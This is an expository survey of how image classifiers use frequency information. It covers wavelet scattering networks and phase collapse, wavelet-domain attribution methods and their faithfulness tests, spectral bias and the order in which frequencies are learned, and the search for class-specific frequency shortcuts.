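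Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, explain how taking absolute values of wavelet coefficients can help a classifier. In photographs, the same texture or edge can appear in many places. If every small shift is equally likely, a wavelet coefficient is positive as often as it is negative, so its average is zero in every class. The average image of each class is then a uniform colour, and a linear classifier has little else to use. Taking absolute values, which they call a phase collapse, removes the phase and leaves averages that can differ between classes.

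The coefficient in the earlier example followed a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. Its average is zero for both, but its average absolute value is about 0.8 for cats and 1.6 for dogs. A single coefficient identified the class correctly at most 66% of the time, while the average of 16 independent absolute values would do so about 96% of the time.

Absolute values can reveal differences that second moments miss, as in the earlier example of two classes with identical second moments. Bruna and Mallat show this with two textures that have the same power spectrum but look very different. First-round features could not tell the textures apart, but the squared distance between their second-round features was five times the normal variation within one texture.

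### Results with fixed features

On MNIST, Bruna and Mallat trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes, on scattering features. Its error was 0.43%. The same kind of classifier had an error of 1.4% on raw pixels and 0.8% on the magnitudes of local Fourier transforms, while a convolutional network of the time had an error of 0.53%. Scattering features had a larger advantage when there was little training data. With 300 training images, a simpler classifier on scattering features had an error of 4.7%, compared with 7.2% for the convolutional network. With 10,000 images, their errors were about equal.

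Textures suit the method even better, because the position of a detail hardly matters. Bruna and Mallat used photographs of 61 materials, taken under varying light and angles. With the same simple classifier, the error was 17% on pixels, 1% on the power spectrum and 0.2% on scattering features. So when a picture shows a single material, the power spectrum alone is almost always enough to identify the class.

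Photographs of objects are much harder to classify. In Zarka and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 39.5% with pixels and 72.3% with scattering features. On ImageNet, scattering features gave only 27.0%. Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of features and classifier rather than from wavelets themselves. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) lists 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a support vector machine using a version of scattering that also handles rotations.

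### Adding learned parts

Zarka and colleagues kept the wavelets fixed but mixed the maps between rounds using learned weights. At each position, every new map is a weighted sum of the existing maps. The network can combine directions, scales and colours this way, but all spatial filtering still comes from the wavelets. They then added a thresholding step, which reduces the variation within each class.

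Guth and colleagues dropped the thresholding and kept the absolute value as the only nonlinear operation. If $W$ is the wavelet filtering and $P_j$ the learned mixing at layer $j$, each layer computes

$$x_{j+1} = |W P_j x_j| .$$

In a second version, a skip connection also passes on the coefficients $W P_j x_j$ with their phases intact, so that training can choose which phases to keep. The table compares these networks with ResNets of similar depth:

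| Features | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 72.3% | 27.0% |
| Learned mixing | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| Learned mixing and thresholding | 92.4% | 70.3% |
| Phase collapse | 88.3% | 64.1% |
| Phase collapse with skip connections | 92.3% | 69.9% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 91.2% | 69.8% |

To test whether the absolute value was essential, Guth and colleagues replaced it with thresholding, which shrinks coefficients but preserves their phases. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.3% to 63.3% without skip connections, and from 92.3% to 77.5% with them. Three other functions that preserve phase also did much worse than the absolute value. Without skip connections, all four did worse than scattering with no learned mixing. Shrinking a coefficient does not change how often it is positive or negative, so the class averages remain at zero.

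The size of this effect depends on how objects are positioned in a dataset's images. In smaller networks with learned filters, Zarka and colleagues found errors on MNIST of 1.3% with absolute values and 1.4% with thresholding. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 28.1% and 34.8%. MNIST digits are centred, so the average 3 looks different from the average 7, and removing phase matters less. In CIFAR-10, objects appear in varying positions and the class averages are nearly uniform.

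Guth and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that phase collapse is both necessary and sufficient to separate image classes linearly. The network that collapsed every phase was almost 6 points less accurate than the ResNet on ImageNet, and it caught up only when skip connections let some phases through. Guth and colleagues suggest that these phases record where features are, which matters when, for example, the sky is usually at the top. The evidence that phase collapse is necessary covers only the alternatives they tried, so other nonlinear operations might also work.

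An ordinary network could also perform a phase collapse. Most convolutional networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, so $|u| = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. For complex coefficients, Guth and colleagues show that adding the ReLU outputs of four copies of a filter, each shifted by a quarter of a cycle, approximates the absolute value. The first layers of trained networks contain groups of similar filters with shifted phases. This makes it plausible that ResNets collapse phases, though equal accuracy does not prove that two networks compute the same features.

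### What the gap suggests

Fixed scattering seems to perform worse than a ResNet mostly because it lacks learned combinations of features. Adding learned mixing while keeping the wavelets fixed nearly closes the gap. A wavelet can detect an edge or a stripe of a given size, but recognising an ear or a wheel requires particular combinations of edges, textures and colours, which depend on the classes in the dataset.

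Accuracy also depends on where the learning takes place. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) applied a learned dictionary of patterns after the whole scattering transform, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.1% to 51.6%. Zarka and colleagues did much better by learning at every scale. However, *Scaling the Scattering Transform* reached 68.7% by placing a 10-layer ResNet, with its own learned spatial filters, on top of fixed scattering features, compared with 68.9% for a ResNet-18 trained from pixels. Fixed wavelets can therefore replace the early layers of a network with almost no loss of accuracy, as Bruna and Mallat had proposed. The hybrid was slightly larger, with 12.8 million parameters to the ResNet-18's 11.7 million.

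These comparisons show what is sufficient to match a small network. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* lists a 200-layer ResNet at 78.3%, about 10 points above its hybrid, and learned spatial filters may give the best networks something that wavelets lack. The theory is also unfinished. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) attempts to analyse mathematically how well the fixed transform separates inputs.

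### Masks over wavelet coefficients

A good classifier can be built on wavelet coefficients, but that does not show which coefficients an existing network uses. Attribution methods try to identify what a network uses in a single image. The most common ones produce a heat map of important pixels. The map may show that a network responds to an elephant's ear, but not whether it uses the ear's outline or its wrinkles. Wavelet coefficients separate the outline from the wrinkles by scale.

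Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, introduced a method called CartoonX, which searches for a small set of coefficients that preserves the network's output. Let $z$ be the wavelet coefficients of image $x$, $T^{-1}$ the transform back to pixels, and $f$ the network. The method gives each coefficient a number between 0 and 1, and chooses these numbers, the mask $m$, to minimise

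$$\mathbb{E}_v\; d\Bigl(f(x),\; f\bigl(T^{-1}(m \odot z + (1-m) \odot v)\bigr)\Bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $v$ is random noise that replaces the masked coefficients. The first term, the distortion, measures how much the output changes on average. The second term limits how many coefficients the mask keeps, as in the search for Fourier masks. An optimiser starts with an initial mask, computes how the total depends on each entry, and adjusts all the entries in small steps. Unlike a Fourier mask, a wavelet mask can keep fine detail in one part of the image and discard it elsewhere.

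In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021), Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues report lower distortion with fewer coefficients than competing methods. They also report that masks over pixels produce rough, jittery pictures, while masks over wavelets produce smooth regions with clear edges, which people find easier to interpret. But this readability is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because a small set of wavelet coefficients tends to look like a simplified drawing whether or not the network uses them.

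### Artefacts

Masking can create structure that was not in the image. If a pixel mask keeps half of a uniform grey wall and blackens the rest, it creates a sharp edge in the middle of the wall. The network may respond to that edge, and the optimiser may even favour masks that create such edges because they help produce the target output.

Wavelet masks have a similar problem. A row of four pixels with values 8, 8, 8 and 0 has one edge, between the third and fourth pixels. If a mask removes the finest Haar coefficients, both pixels in each pair take the pair's mean, and the row becomes 8, 8, 4 and 4. The edge is now weaker and lies between the second and third pixels, where the original was uniform. Smoother wavelets spread such errors out instead of producing blocks.

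One remedy is to require the mask to vary smoothly across the image. This prevents jagged artefacts, but a smooth mask cannot separate a thin whisker from the fur beside it. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShearletX, a method that drops the smoothness requirement. It uses shearlets, which are elongated ripples that can follow an edge in many directions, and requires the explanation to contain few of them. The resulting explanation consists of a few edges, textures and smooth areas. The researchers report that ShearletX outperformed earlier masking methods, but they used new metrics proposed in the same paper, so a test on independent metrics would be more convincing.

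### Estimates from random masks and gradients

Other methods score every coefficient instead of searching for one good mask. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) divides the wavelet transform of an image into a grid of 28 by 28 cells and masks the cells at random. It estimates how much each cell contributes to the variation in the network's output, alone and in combination with other cells. The method needs $N(K+2)$ altered images for $K$ cells, where $N$ controls the precision. With 784 cells, even $N = 10$ requires running the network 7,860 times to explain one image.

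*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients, which take much less compute. The gradient measures how much the output for a class would change if each coefficient changed slightly, and one pass through the network gives it for all coefficients. Because single gradients are erratic, the paper averages them either over noisy copies of the image or along a path from a blank image to the real one. The second method, called integrated gradients, also multiplies each average by the size of the coefficient.

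With an orthonormal transform, the gradient for the wavelet coefficients is the wavelet transform of the gradient for the pixels. The method therefore presents the same information about the network in a form that can be more useful. Suppose that a model's output is the top-minus-bottom coefficient of the earlier block with pixels 9, 7, 5 and 3. With a blank block as the baseline, integrated gradients assign the four pixels contributions of 4.5, 3.5, −2.5 and −1.5. In wavelet space, the top-minus-bottom coefficient gets a contribution of 4 and the others get zero. Both sets add up to the output, 4, but only the wavelet contributions identify the pattern that the model uses.

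### Tests of faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if the features it ranks highest really affect the output. Kasmi and colleagues test this by deletion and insertion. In the deletion test, they remove features from an image in order of importance and track the probability that the network gives to its class. A low average score is good, because it means that the probability falls quickly. In the insertion test, they start from a baseline image and add the most important features first, so a high score is good. These are their results for an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet images:

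| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets, integrated gradients | 0.447 | 0.049 | 0.398 |
| Wavelets, averaged over noisy copies | 0.419 | 0.097 | 0.322 |
| GradCAM (heat map from a late layer) | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.061 |
| Pixels, averaged over noisy copies | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.010 |
| Pixels, plain gradient | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.008 |
| Pixels, integrated gradients | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.000 |

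Kasmi and colleagues measure faithfulness as the difference between the two scores. The values they print for the two wavelet methods, 0.370 and 0.350, do not match the other columns, but the ranking is the same either way. The wavelet methods did not keep their advantage on sound recordings, where integrated gradients without wavelets had a higher faithfulness score than either.

The large gap on images may be due as much to the features as to how they are ranked. As with the CT scans, a few coarse wavelet coefficients preserve far more of an image than the same number of pixels, so adding them first quickly makes the image recognisable, and removing them first quickly destroys it. A useful control would rank the wavelet coefficients by size alone, without using the network. If that ranking scored nearly as well, most of the gap would come from how efficiently wavelets compress images. The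 altered images also look unlike anything in the training set, which complicates this test as it does filtering experiments.

### From single images to a dataset

The obvious way to extend explanations of single images to a dataset is to average them. Kasmi and colleagues added up the importance of all coefficients at each scale, rescaled the totals so that every image counted equally, and averaged them over 1,000 ImageNet images. An ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ResNets did. This agrees with earlier filtering studies, although Kasmi and colleagues' method required no filtering.

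Such an average describes particular networks on a particular set of images, and it can hide differences between those images. If a network gets 90% of its evidence from fine scales in half the images and 10% in the other half, the average is 50%, although no single image has that share. One would need the spread within each class as well as the mean. The finest scale's total can also be large even if no single coefficient matters much, because that scale has 768 of the 1,024 coefficients in a full Haar transform of a 32 by 32 image. Running the same calculation on an untrained network would show what share to expect without learning.

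Each scale must also correspond to the same physical size in every picture, as it does in aerial images taken at a fixed resolution. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) studies networks that detect rooftop solar panels. In its Google images, details of 1 to 2 pixels correspond to objects 0.1 to 0.2 metres across. In ImageNet, a dog may fill the frame or occupy a corner, so the same fur appears at different scales. Positions are even harder to average unless the objects are aligned.

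Finally, the averages need to be tested on new images. Researchers could use half of the images to identify the scales and directions that matter for each class, then remove those from the other half and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing other coefficients of equal energy. Because the choice of what to remove would depend only on the class, it could not steer the network towards an answer image by image, as an optimised mask can. If several network designs, each trained more than once, lost accuracy in the same way, the result would probably reflect the dataset rather than the quirks of one network. Researchers could then check whether the coefficients that mattered also differ between classes in statistics that require no trained model, such as the HO-GSVD patterns. If they did, this would suggest that the networks had learned a difference already visible in the second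 moments of the data. If they did not, the networks would have to be relying on phase, combinations of coefficients or higher moments.

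## Which frequencies are learned first, and why?

Networks trained on ordinary photographs usually learn coarse structure early, most likely because photographs have most of their power at low input frequencies and coarse structure is quite informative about the label. Spectral bias, which researchers often cite as the explanation, concerns function frequency, or how rapidly a network's output varies with its input. It does not by itself determine which image details a classifier learns first.

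### Spectral bias

Spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying part of a target function before its rapid variations. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) formalizes this by writing the network's remaining error as a weighted sum of basis functions, ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. Spectral bias then means that the weights of the smooth functions shrink faster during training.

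In the main experiment of *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, ranging from 5 to 50 cycles. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. The input was a single number, so input frequency played no part. Small random changes to a trained network's parameters worsened its fit to the fast waves most. The researchers suggest that rapid variation requires large and finely tuned parameters. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reduces the error in many small steps and increases the parameters only gradually.

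Researchers also trained networks on MNIST digits after adding to the labels a wave that oscillated with the overall size of the image's pixel values. With a fast wave, the error measured against the clean labels fell early in training, then rose again as the network fitted the wave. A slow wave harmed performance more because the network learned it readily along with the digits.

Xu and colleagues tested ordinary classification by splitting the labels, instead of the images, into a smooth part and a remainder. The smooth part for image $x_i$ is a weighted average of the labels of nearby images:

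$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, G(x_i - x_j)}{\sum_j G(x_i - x_j)}, \qquad G(d) = e^{-|d|^2/2\delta}.$$

The constant $\delta$ sets how far the average reaches. Where all the neighbours share a label, the smooth part nearly equals that label. Where labels alternate from one image to the next, they average out, and the variation goes into the remainder. In every network tested, including the 16-layer VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the outputs matched the smooth part much sooner than the remainder. By contrast, the Jacobi method, an older step-by-step procedure for solving differential equations, fits high frequencies first.

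Later work found the same tendency in other settings. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, trained a convolutional network to separate two classes and plotted the boundary between them, which was smooth at first and developed finer wiggles over thousands of passes through the data. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found spectral bias in modern classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequencies overall and lower them only near the examples of each class.

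### From function frequency to input frequency

A classifier that responds to a single wave, coarse or fine, can be a linear function of the pixels, like the checkerboard model described earlier. Spectral bias therefore gives no reason to favor coarse waves over fine ones, or the reverse, unless they differ in strength.

In photographs, spectral bias usually favours low image frequencies because they are stronger. Suppose that two classes have coefficients of $+1$ and $-1$ at frequency 1, and of $+1/8$ and $-1/8$ at frequency 8, as the power law implies. Either coefficient identifies the class perfectly, but a function that uses frequency 8 has to switch labels over an eighth of the distance, so it is eight times as steep. Spectral bias therefore favours frequency 1. If frequency 8 were the stronger one, the same bias would favour fine detail. This fits a further finding by Fridovich-Keil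 and colleagues that spectral bias is sensitive to the low frequencies prevalent in natural images.

One of Xu and colleagues' tests shows how the two meanings of frequency differ. They measured how the output oscillates along the first principal component of the images, the direction in which the images vary most. In photographs this is usually a broad pattern of light and dark, so even the high function frequencies in this test describe the response to a low input frequency. They report similar results for other directions.

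Which frequencies a network learns easily also depends on how the data are arranged. Rahaman and colleagues placed data points along a closed, flower-shaped curve and gave them labels that alternated many times around it. With more petals, the networks learned fast alternations more easily. Points on neighbouring petals can be far apart along the curve but close together in the plane, or the reverse, so a function that oscillates rapidly along the curve may vary slowly across the plane. Image datasets probably have complicated shapes too, which makes it hard to predict a task's difficulty from the labels alone.

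### Learning rates in a linear model

A linear model shows exactly how the power spectrum can set the order of learning. Let $x_k$ be the strength of wave $k$ in an image, with a mean of zero over the dataset, and let $\tau_k$ be its power, the average of $x_k^2$. The model's output is the weighted sum $\sum_k v_k x_k$, and training minimises half the average squared difference between this output and the label $y$. With very small steps, gradient descent changes each weight at the speed

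$$\frac{dv_k}{dt} = \text{average of } x_k\Bigl(y - \sum_j v_j x_j\Bigr).$$

If the strengths of different waves are uncorrelated, every product of two different waves averages to zero. Writing $c_k$ for the average of $x_k y$, we get

$$\frac{dv_k}{dt} = c_k - \tau_k v_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_k(t) = \frac{c_k}{\tau_k}\left(1 - e^{-\tau_k t}\right)$$

for a weight that starts at zero. The weight approaches its final value, $c_k/\tau_k$, at a rate equal to the power of the data at that frequency. If power falls as one over frequency squared, frequency 8 takes 64 times as long as frequency 1. This table shows how far each weight has come when the weight at frequency 1 has reached 99% of its final value:

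| Frequency | Relative power | Share of final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 68% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 25% |
| 8 | 1/64 | 7% |
| 16 | 1/256 | 2% |

The exponent strongly affects how much more slowly high frequencies are learned. *How Data Organization Shapes Neural Network Learning* (Pirovano) reports a fitted exponent of 2.66 for the average spectrum of CIFAR-10. With that exponent, frequency 8 is learned about 250 times more slowly than frequency 1.

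The assumption that different waves are uncorrelated is reasonable for photographs. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) checked it on natural images in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*. They also gave the solution for correlated data, in which the principal components replace the waves. Hacohen and Weinshall showed that the same statistics govern how fast linear networks with many wide layers learn.

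At the very start of training, weight $k$ grows at speed $c_k$ and reduces the loss at speed $c_k^2$, where $c_k$ depends on both the strength of the wave and its correlation with the label. Under the power law, a wave at frequency 8 needs a correlation eight times as high as a wave at frequency 1 to reduce the loss equally fast. If the correlations are 0.9 for frequency 8 and 0.1 for frequency 1, the frequency-8 wave is slightly ahead at first, although its weight still takes 64 times as long to settle. The linear model therefore predicts an early preference for low frequencies in photographs, unless a high frequency is informative enough to overcome it.

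### True and shuffled labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested how much the labels matter by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with randomly shuffled ones. The first network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the second needed 300 to reach a comparable training accuracy. Throughout training, the researchers also tested both networks on low-pass copies of the training images.

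The strictest filter had a radius of 4, which keeps 49 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel. After one epoch, the network trained on true labels classified about 40% of these blurred images correctly, while the network trained on shuffled labels had barely learned to classify any of them. Both networks were trained on the same images, with the same power spectrum, so power alone cannot explain the difference. The link between coarse structure and the labels must also matter.

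The researchers interpret the second result as evidence that a network treats low and high frequencies equally when the labels are random, but the experiment does not establish this. To memorise random labels, a network has to tell individual images apart, and many images look alike when only 49 coefficients per channel remain. The network may therefore need fine detail for this task even if it would otherwise favour coarse structure. In the linear model, shuffling reduces every correlation to roughly chance level, but the low-frequency weights still settle sooner.

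The result for true labels is also incomplete because the researchers tested only low-pass copies. The curves show that the network learned coarse structure early, but not how much fine detail it had learned by then. Later papers have nevertheless stated the finding more broadly. Li and colleagues base their claim about input frequency on it, and *Deep Edge Filter* (2025) includes the frequency principle in a survey of frequency research centred on images.

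Wang, Wu and colleagues conjecture that networks learn coarse structure first because doing so reduces the loss most steeply. In the linear model, the early reduction from each wave is $c_k^2$. Their evidence for the conjecture is indirect, because they cite the higher test accuracy of networks trained on low frequencies alone, while the order of learning depends on how fast the training loss falls.

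Another of their experiments fits the idea that signal strength matters. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size during training, and a network that used it picked up more information from both low and high frequencies than one that didn't. The researchers suggest that it helps to even out signals of different sizes, such as strong coarse structure and faint detail. In the linear model, rescaling every wave to the same power would completely remove the differences in rate. Batch normalisation does not rescale each frequency separately, so its effect should be weaker.

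### Images with one distinctive band

These influences are hard to separate in natural images, because the low frequencies are both strong and informative. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) therefore created artificial images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the spectrum into four bands and built four datasets, each designed to make a different band distinctive. In each dataset, one class contained only the distinctive band, two contained only the other three bands, and the last contained all four. To distinguish the two classes with the same bands, they added a set of diagonal waves to one and removed those waves from all the other classes.

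The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and measured its F1-score for every class over the first 500 training steps. This score is high when the network finds most images of a class and seldom assigns other images to it. In all four datasets, the network first learned the class that contained only the distinctive band, whether that band was the lowest or the highest. It learned the class with the diagonal waves next. They conclude that networks first learn the frequencies that best distinguish the classes, which may be low or high.

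The experiment clearly shows that a network can learn to recognise a class without low frequencies before any other. It is weaker evidence that the network learned high frequencies first. When the highest band was the distinctive one, the other three classes all contained low frequencies, so a network could have recognised the high-frequency class by its lack of coarse structure, without using the fine detail. That class was also the simplest by design, which may have mattered more than its frequencies.

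The datasets also favour high frequencies more than photographs do. A class made only of the highest band has all its energy there, whereas photographs have little energy in that band. The linear model would therefore also predict faster learning of fine detail in such images. A stricter test would give every class the same power in every band, with one cue in the low band and an equally reliable cue in the high band. The researchers could then vary the strength of each cue and see which the network learned first.

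They also trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and report that it learned zebras and hummingbirds particularly early. Zebra images have unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird images have unusually low energy at almost all frequencies. The evidence for zebras is that the network's zebra predictions were more often correct than its predictions for other classes. The evidence for hummingbirds is that it found a larger share of them than of the other classes, which a network can do simply by labelling too many images as hummingbirds. Distinctive spectra may also be rare in other datasets. Pirovano found that the average spectra of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are nearly the same after averaging over direction.

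### Weight decay and sensitivity after training

The order of learning can leave a lasting preference if training stops before the slow weights have settled. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, produces a similar preference however long training lasts. In the linear model, it changes the final weight from $c_k/\tau_k$ to

$$v_k = \frac{c_k}{\tau_k + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that power falls as one over frequency squared and that $\lambda$ is 1/64 of the power at frequency 1. The penalty then leaves 98% of the weight at frequency 1, half of it at frequency 8 and a fifth of it at frequency 16.

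Godfrey and colleagues extended this analysis to linear convolutional networks with several layers. They proved that the penalty increasingly favours solutions that use few frequencies as layers are added. They defined a network's sensitivity to a wave as the average change in its output when a very small amount of that wave is added to an image. From their proof, they predicted that the sensitivity of ordinary networks would follow the spectrum of the training images, and would do so more closely in deeper networks and in networks with stronger weight decay.

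They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, using both the original images and high-pass versions. In simple convolutional networks, all three predictions held. Networks trained on the original images were most sensitive to low frequencies, while training on the high-pass versions shifted sensitivity towards the frequencies that remained. The sensitivity of VGG networks also followed the spectrum of the training images, but the effect of depth was unclear for those trained on the original images.

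The predictions could fail in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The theory therefore does not cover ResNets, which use these connections and are one of the most common designs. Training with a different objective, which compares images with one another, also produced very different sensitivities.

Networks trained on high-pass images also remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies, although their training images contained none. In the linear model, a weight that no data changes stays at its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it, so this sensitivity could be left over from the initial weights. Godfrey and colleagues therefore measured untrained networks and found that in many cases these were less sensitive to low frequencies than the trained ones, so the initial weights alone could not explain the sensitivity. They suspect that nonlinear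 operations, small filters and pooling (which summarises neighbouring values) contribute to it. Small filters are a plausible cause because a 3 by 3 pixel filter has only nine weights per input channel, and these determine its response to every frequency. Training that strengthens its response at one frequency also changes its response at others, including frequencies absent from the data.

### How much depends on the architecture?

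Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, also measured sensitivity in trained networks. They took the Fourier transform of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and calculated the share of its power in each ring of the spectrum. With the same ResNet-50 architecture, sensitivity was concentrated at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The difference must therefore come from the datasets or from the somewhat different training settings. House numbers remain legible after much stronger blurring than CIFAR-10 images, so a classifier needs less fine detail to read them.

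The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict Godfrey and colleagues, whose networks were most sensitive to low frequencies. Part of the difference comes from the method. Krishnamachari and colleagues add up the power in each ring, while Godfrey and colleagues average the size of the gradient over it. If the gradient at each coefficient is half as large at radius 16 as at radius 1, its power is a quarter as large. But the outer ring has about 16 times as many coefficients, so its total power is about four times as large. Averaging would then show sensitivity falling with frequency, while adding up the power would show it rising.

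However, the method does not explain why Krishnamachari and colleagues' ordinary network made the most errors with medium- to high-frequency waves when they added single waves to CIFAR-10 test images. That test does not depend on the number of coefficients in a ring. Godfrey and colleagues' predictions could fail for the ResNet-50 because it has residual connections, and a visible wave may affect a network differently from a tiny one.

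Architecture seems to matter on ImageNet as well. An Inception-v3 network was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high ones. Many popular convolutional networks had similar profiles. These models were pretrained, so differences in training may have contributed.

The data and architecture do not fully determine which frequencies a network relies on. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a training penalty for sensitivity to frequencies above the lowest third of the range. On CIFAR-10 images blurred with a radius of 5, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.6% to 78.3%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.9% to 87.1%, so fine detail had been helping the network classify them.

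Pirovano makes the strongest claim for the role of architecture, using noise images with random phases, equal contrast and power falling as $1/f^{\alpha}$. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 5, the average activation (the output of the units inside the network) fell in a trained VGG16, most steeply near $\alpha = 2$. A single convolutional layer with random weights behaved the same way, so the effect does not require training on photographs. A fully connected layer with random weights, however, gave nearly constant activation. The steepest fall was near $\alpha = 1$ for one-dimensional signals and near $\alpha = 3$ for three-dimensional volumes.

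"Sensitivity" here means how much the average activation changes with the exponent. A network could be sensitive in this sense without learning any particular frequency first. The peak lies near an exponent of 2, at which every octave of an image holds the same energy. Pirovano suggests that this may explain the peak's position but has not proved it.

To test whether the effect matters for learning, Pirovano changed the exponent of the CIFAR-10 images while preserving their phases, and trained a small convolutional network on each version for 20 epochs. Average accuracy over 30 runs was highest, at 73.9%, with an exponent of 2.1. It was 72.6% with the original images, 63.0% with an exponent of 0 and 61.0% with an exponent of 4. The best exponent is close to the peak in the untrained network, which suggests to Pirovano that the architecture may shape how efficiently the network learns.

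The linear model offers another explanation for the small gain over the original images. Reducing the exponent from 2.66 to 2.1 cuts the ratio of the learning rates at frequencies 1 and 8 from about 250 to about 80, which would help a network learn useful detail within 20 epochs. Training for much longer would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the gain should shrink if slow learning of fine detail causes it.

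## What are frequency shortcuts, and how are they found?

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies from which a model can recognise a class without using the class's meaningful features. *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) introduced the idea and reported that such shortcuts often correspond to textures.

A network can rely on a band of frequencies without having a shortcut. Jo and Bengio's ordinary CIFAR-10 network relied on the frequencies beyond radius 11, but that band holds over 60% of the coefficients and contains both outlines and surface detail for all ten classes. A shortcut is specific to one class and consists of far fewer frequencies, which can lie anywhere in the spectrum. It must also let the network classify an object without using the features that define that object, which can't be established from a list of frequencies alone.

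### Comparing class spectra

Wang and colleagues, who built the artificial four-band images described earlier, developed the most widely used search method in 2023. They applied it to ImageNet-10, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. They began by looking for classes with unusual spectra. Let $E_c(k,l)$ be the average of $|F(k,l)|$ over the images of class $c$. Their measure compares this average with that of every other class:

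$$D_c(k,l) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \operatorname{sign}\bigl(E_c(k,l) - E_{c'}(k,l)\bigr).$$

With ten classes, the score ranges from −9, at frequencies where class $c$ is weaker than all the others, to 9, where it is stronger than all of them. A class stronger than seven others and weaker than two scores 5. Besides the zebras and hummingbirds, Siamese cats stood out for their energy at low frequencies, and container ships for theirs at the frequencies of horizontal and vertical lines.

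The sign discards the size of each difference, so a gap of 0.1% counts as much as a gap of 50%. Within one colour channel, the ten scores at any frequency only rank the classes, and unless two classes tie, they are always −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9. Randomly labelled images would also produce a 9 and a −9 at every frequency. A large region of similar scores is better evidence of a real difference, although a class whose pictures merely have low contrast would score low everywhere. Wang and colleagues caution against using the measure directly to predict which class a network will learn first.

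### Ranking frequencies

The rest of the method uses a trained network. For each class, it has four steps:

1. Remove one frequency from all the test images of the class, and record how much the network's loss rises.
2. Restore that frequency and repeat the test for every other one.
3. Rank the frequencies by the rise in loss and keep the top few per cent, usually 5%. These form the class's dominant frequency map.
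4. Filter the whole test set, including the other classes, so that only these frequencies remain, and run the network on it.

The earlier search, which Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) describe in *DFM-X*, removed one frequency at a time. If removing a frequency reduced performance by more than a threshold, the search kept it. Otherwise, the search deleted that frequency permanently and tested the next one without it. Wang and colleagues criticise this search because its result depends heavily on the order of removal.

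The order in which a search tests frequencies can change which shortcut it finds in the same network. Suppose a network recognises a class by its stripes, and either of two frequencies, A and B, is enough to convey them. A search that starts with A deletes it, because removing it does not reduce performance. B is now essential, so the search keeps B. A search that starts with B keeps A instead.

Testing each frequency on otherwise intact images removes this problem, but the resulting ranking cannot show what frequencies do jointly. In the example, removing only A or only B does no harm, so both rank low and the final map may omit the stripes.

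The ranking may also favour frequencies that are strong in most photographs. For all the networks, the top 1% of frequencies were mainly those of horizontal and vertical lines, where photographs tend to have extra power. Comparing this ranking with one based on power alone would show how much the network's loss adds.

### An example: the zebra

Wang and colleagues judge each map by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of the class's images that the network assigns to that class, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other images that it assigns to that class. They identify a shortcut when both rates are high.

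On unfiltered images, their ResNet-18 had a true-positive rate of 96% for zebras and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The published rates fit a test set of 50 images per class, so the network recognised 48 of the 50 zebras and labelled one of the 450 other images as a zebra. With only the top 5% of zebra frequencies left, the rates were 80% and 11.8%, so the network still recognised 40 zebras but labelled 53 other images as zebras.

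The 40 zebras show that these frequencies are nearly sufficient. Wang and colleagues take the 53 errors as a sign that the frequency set itself biases the network towards "zebra", whatever the picture shows. But a network must output some class even for an image unlike its training data, and it may have a default. If it classified every filtered image as a zebra, both rates would be 100%, although the frequencies would carry no information about zebras.

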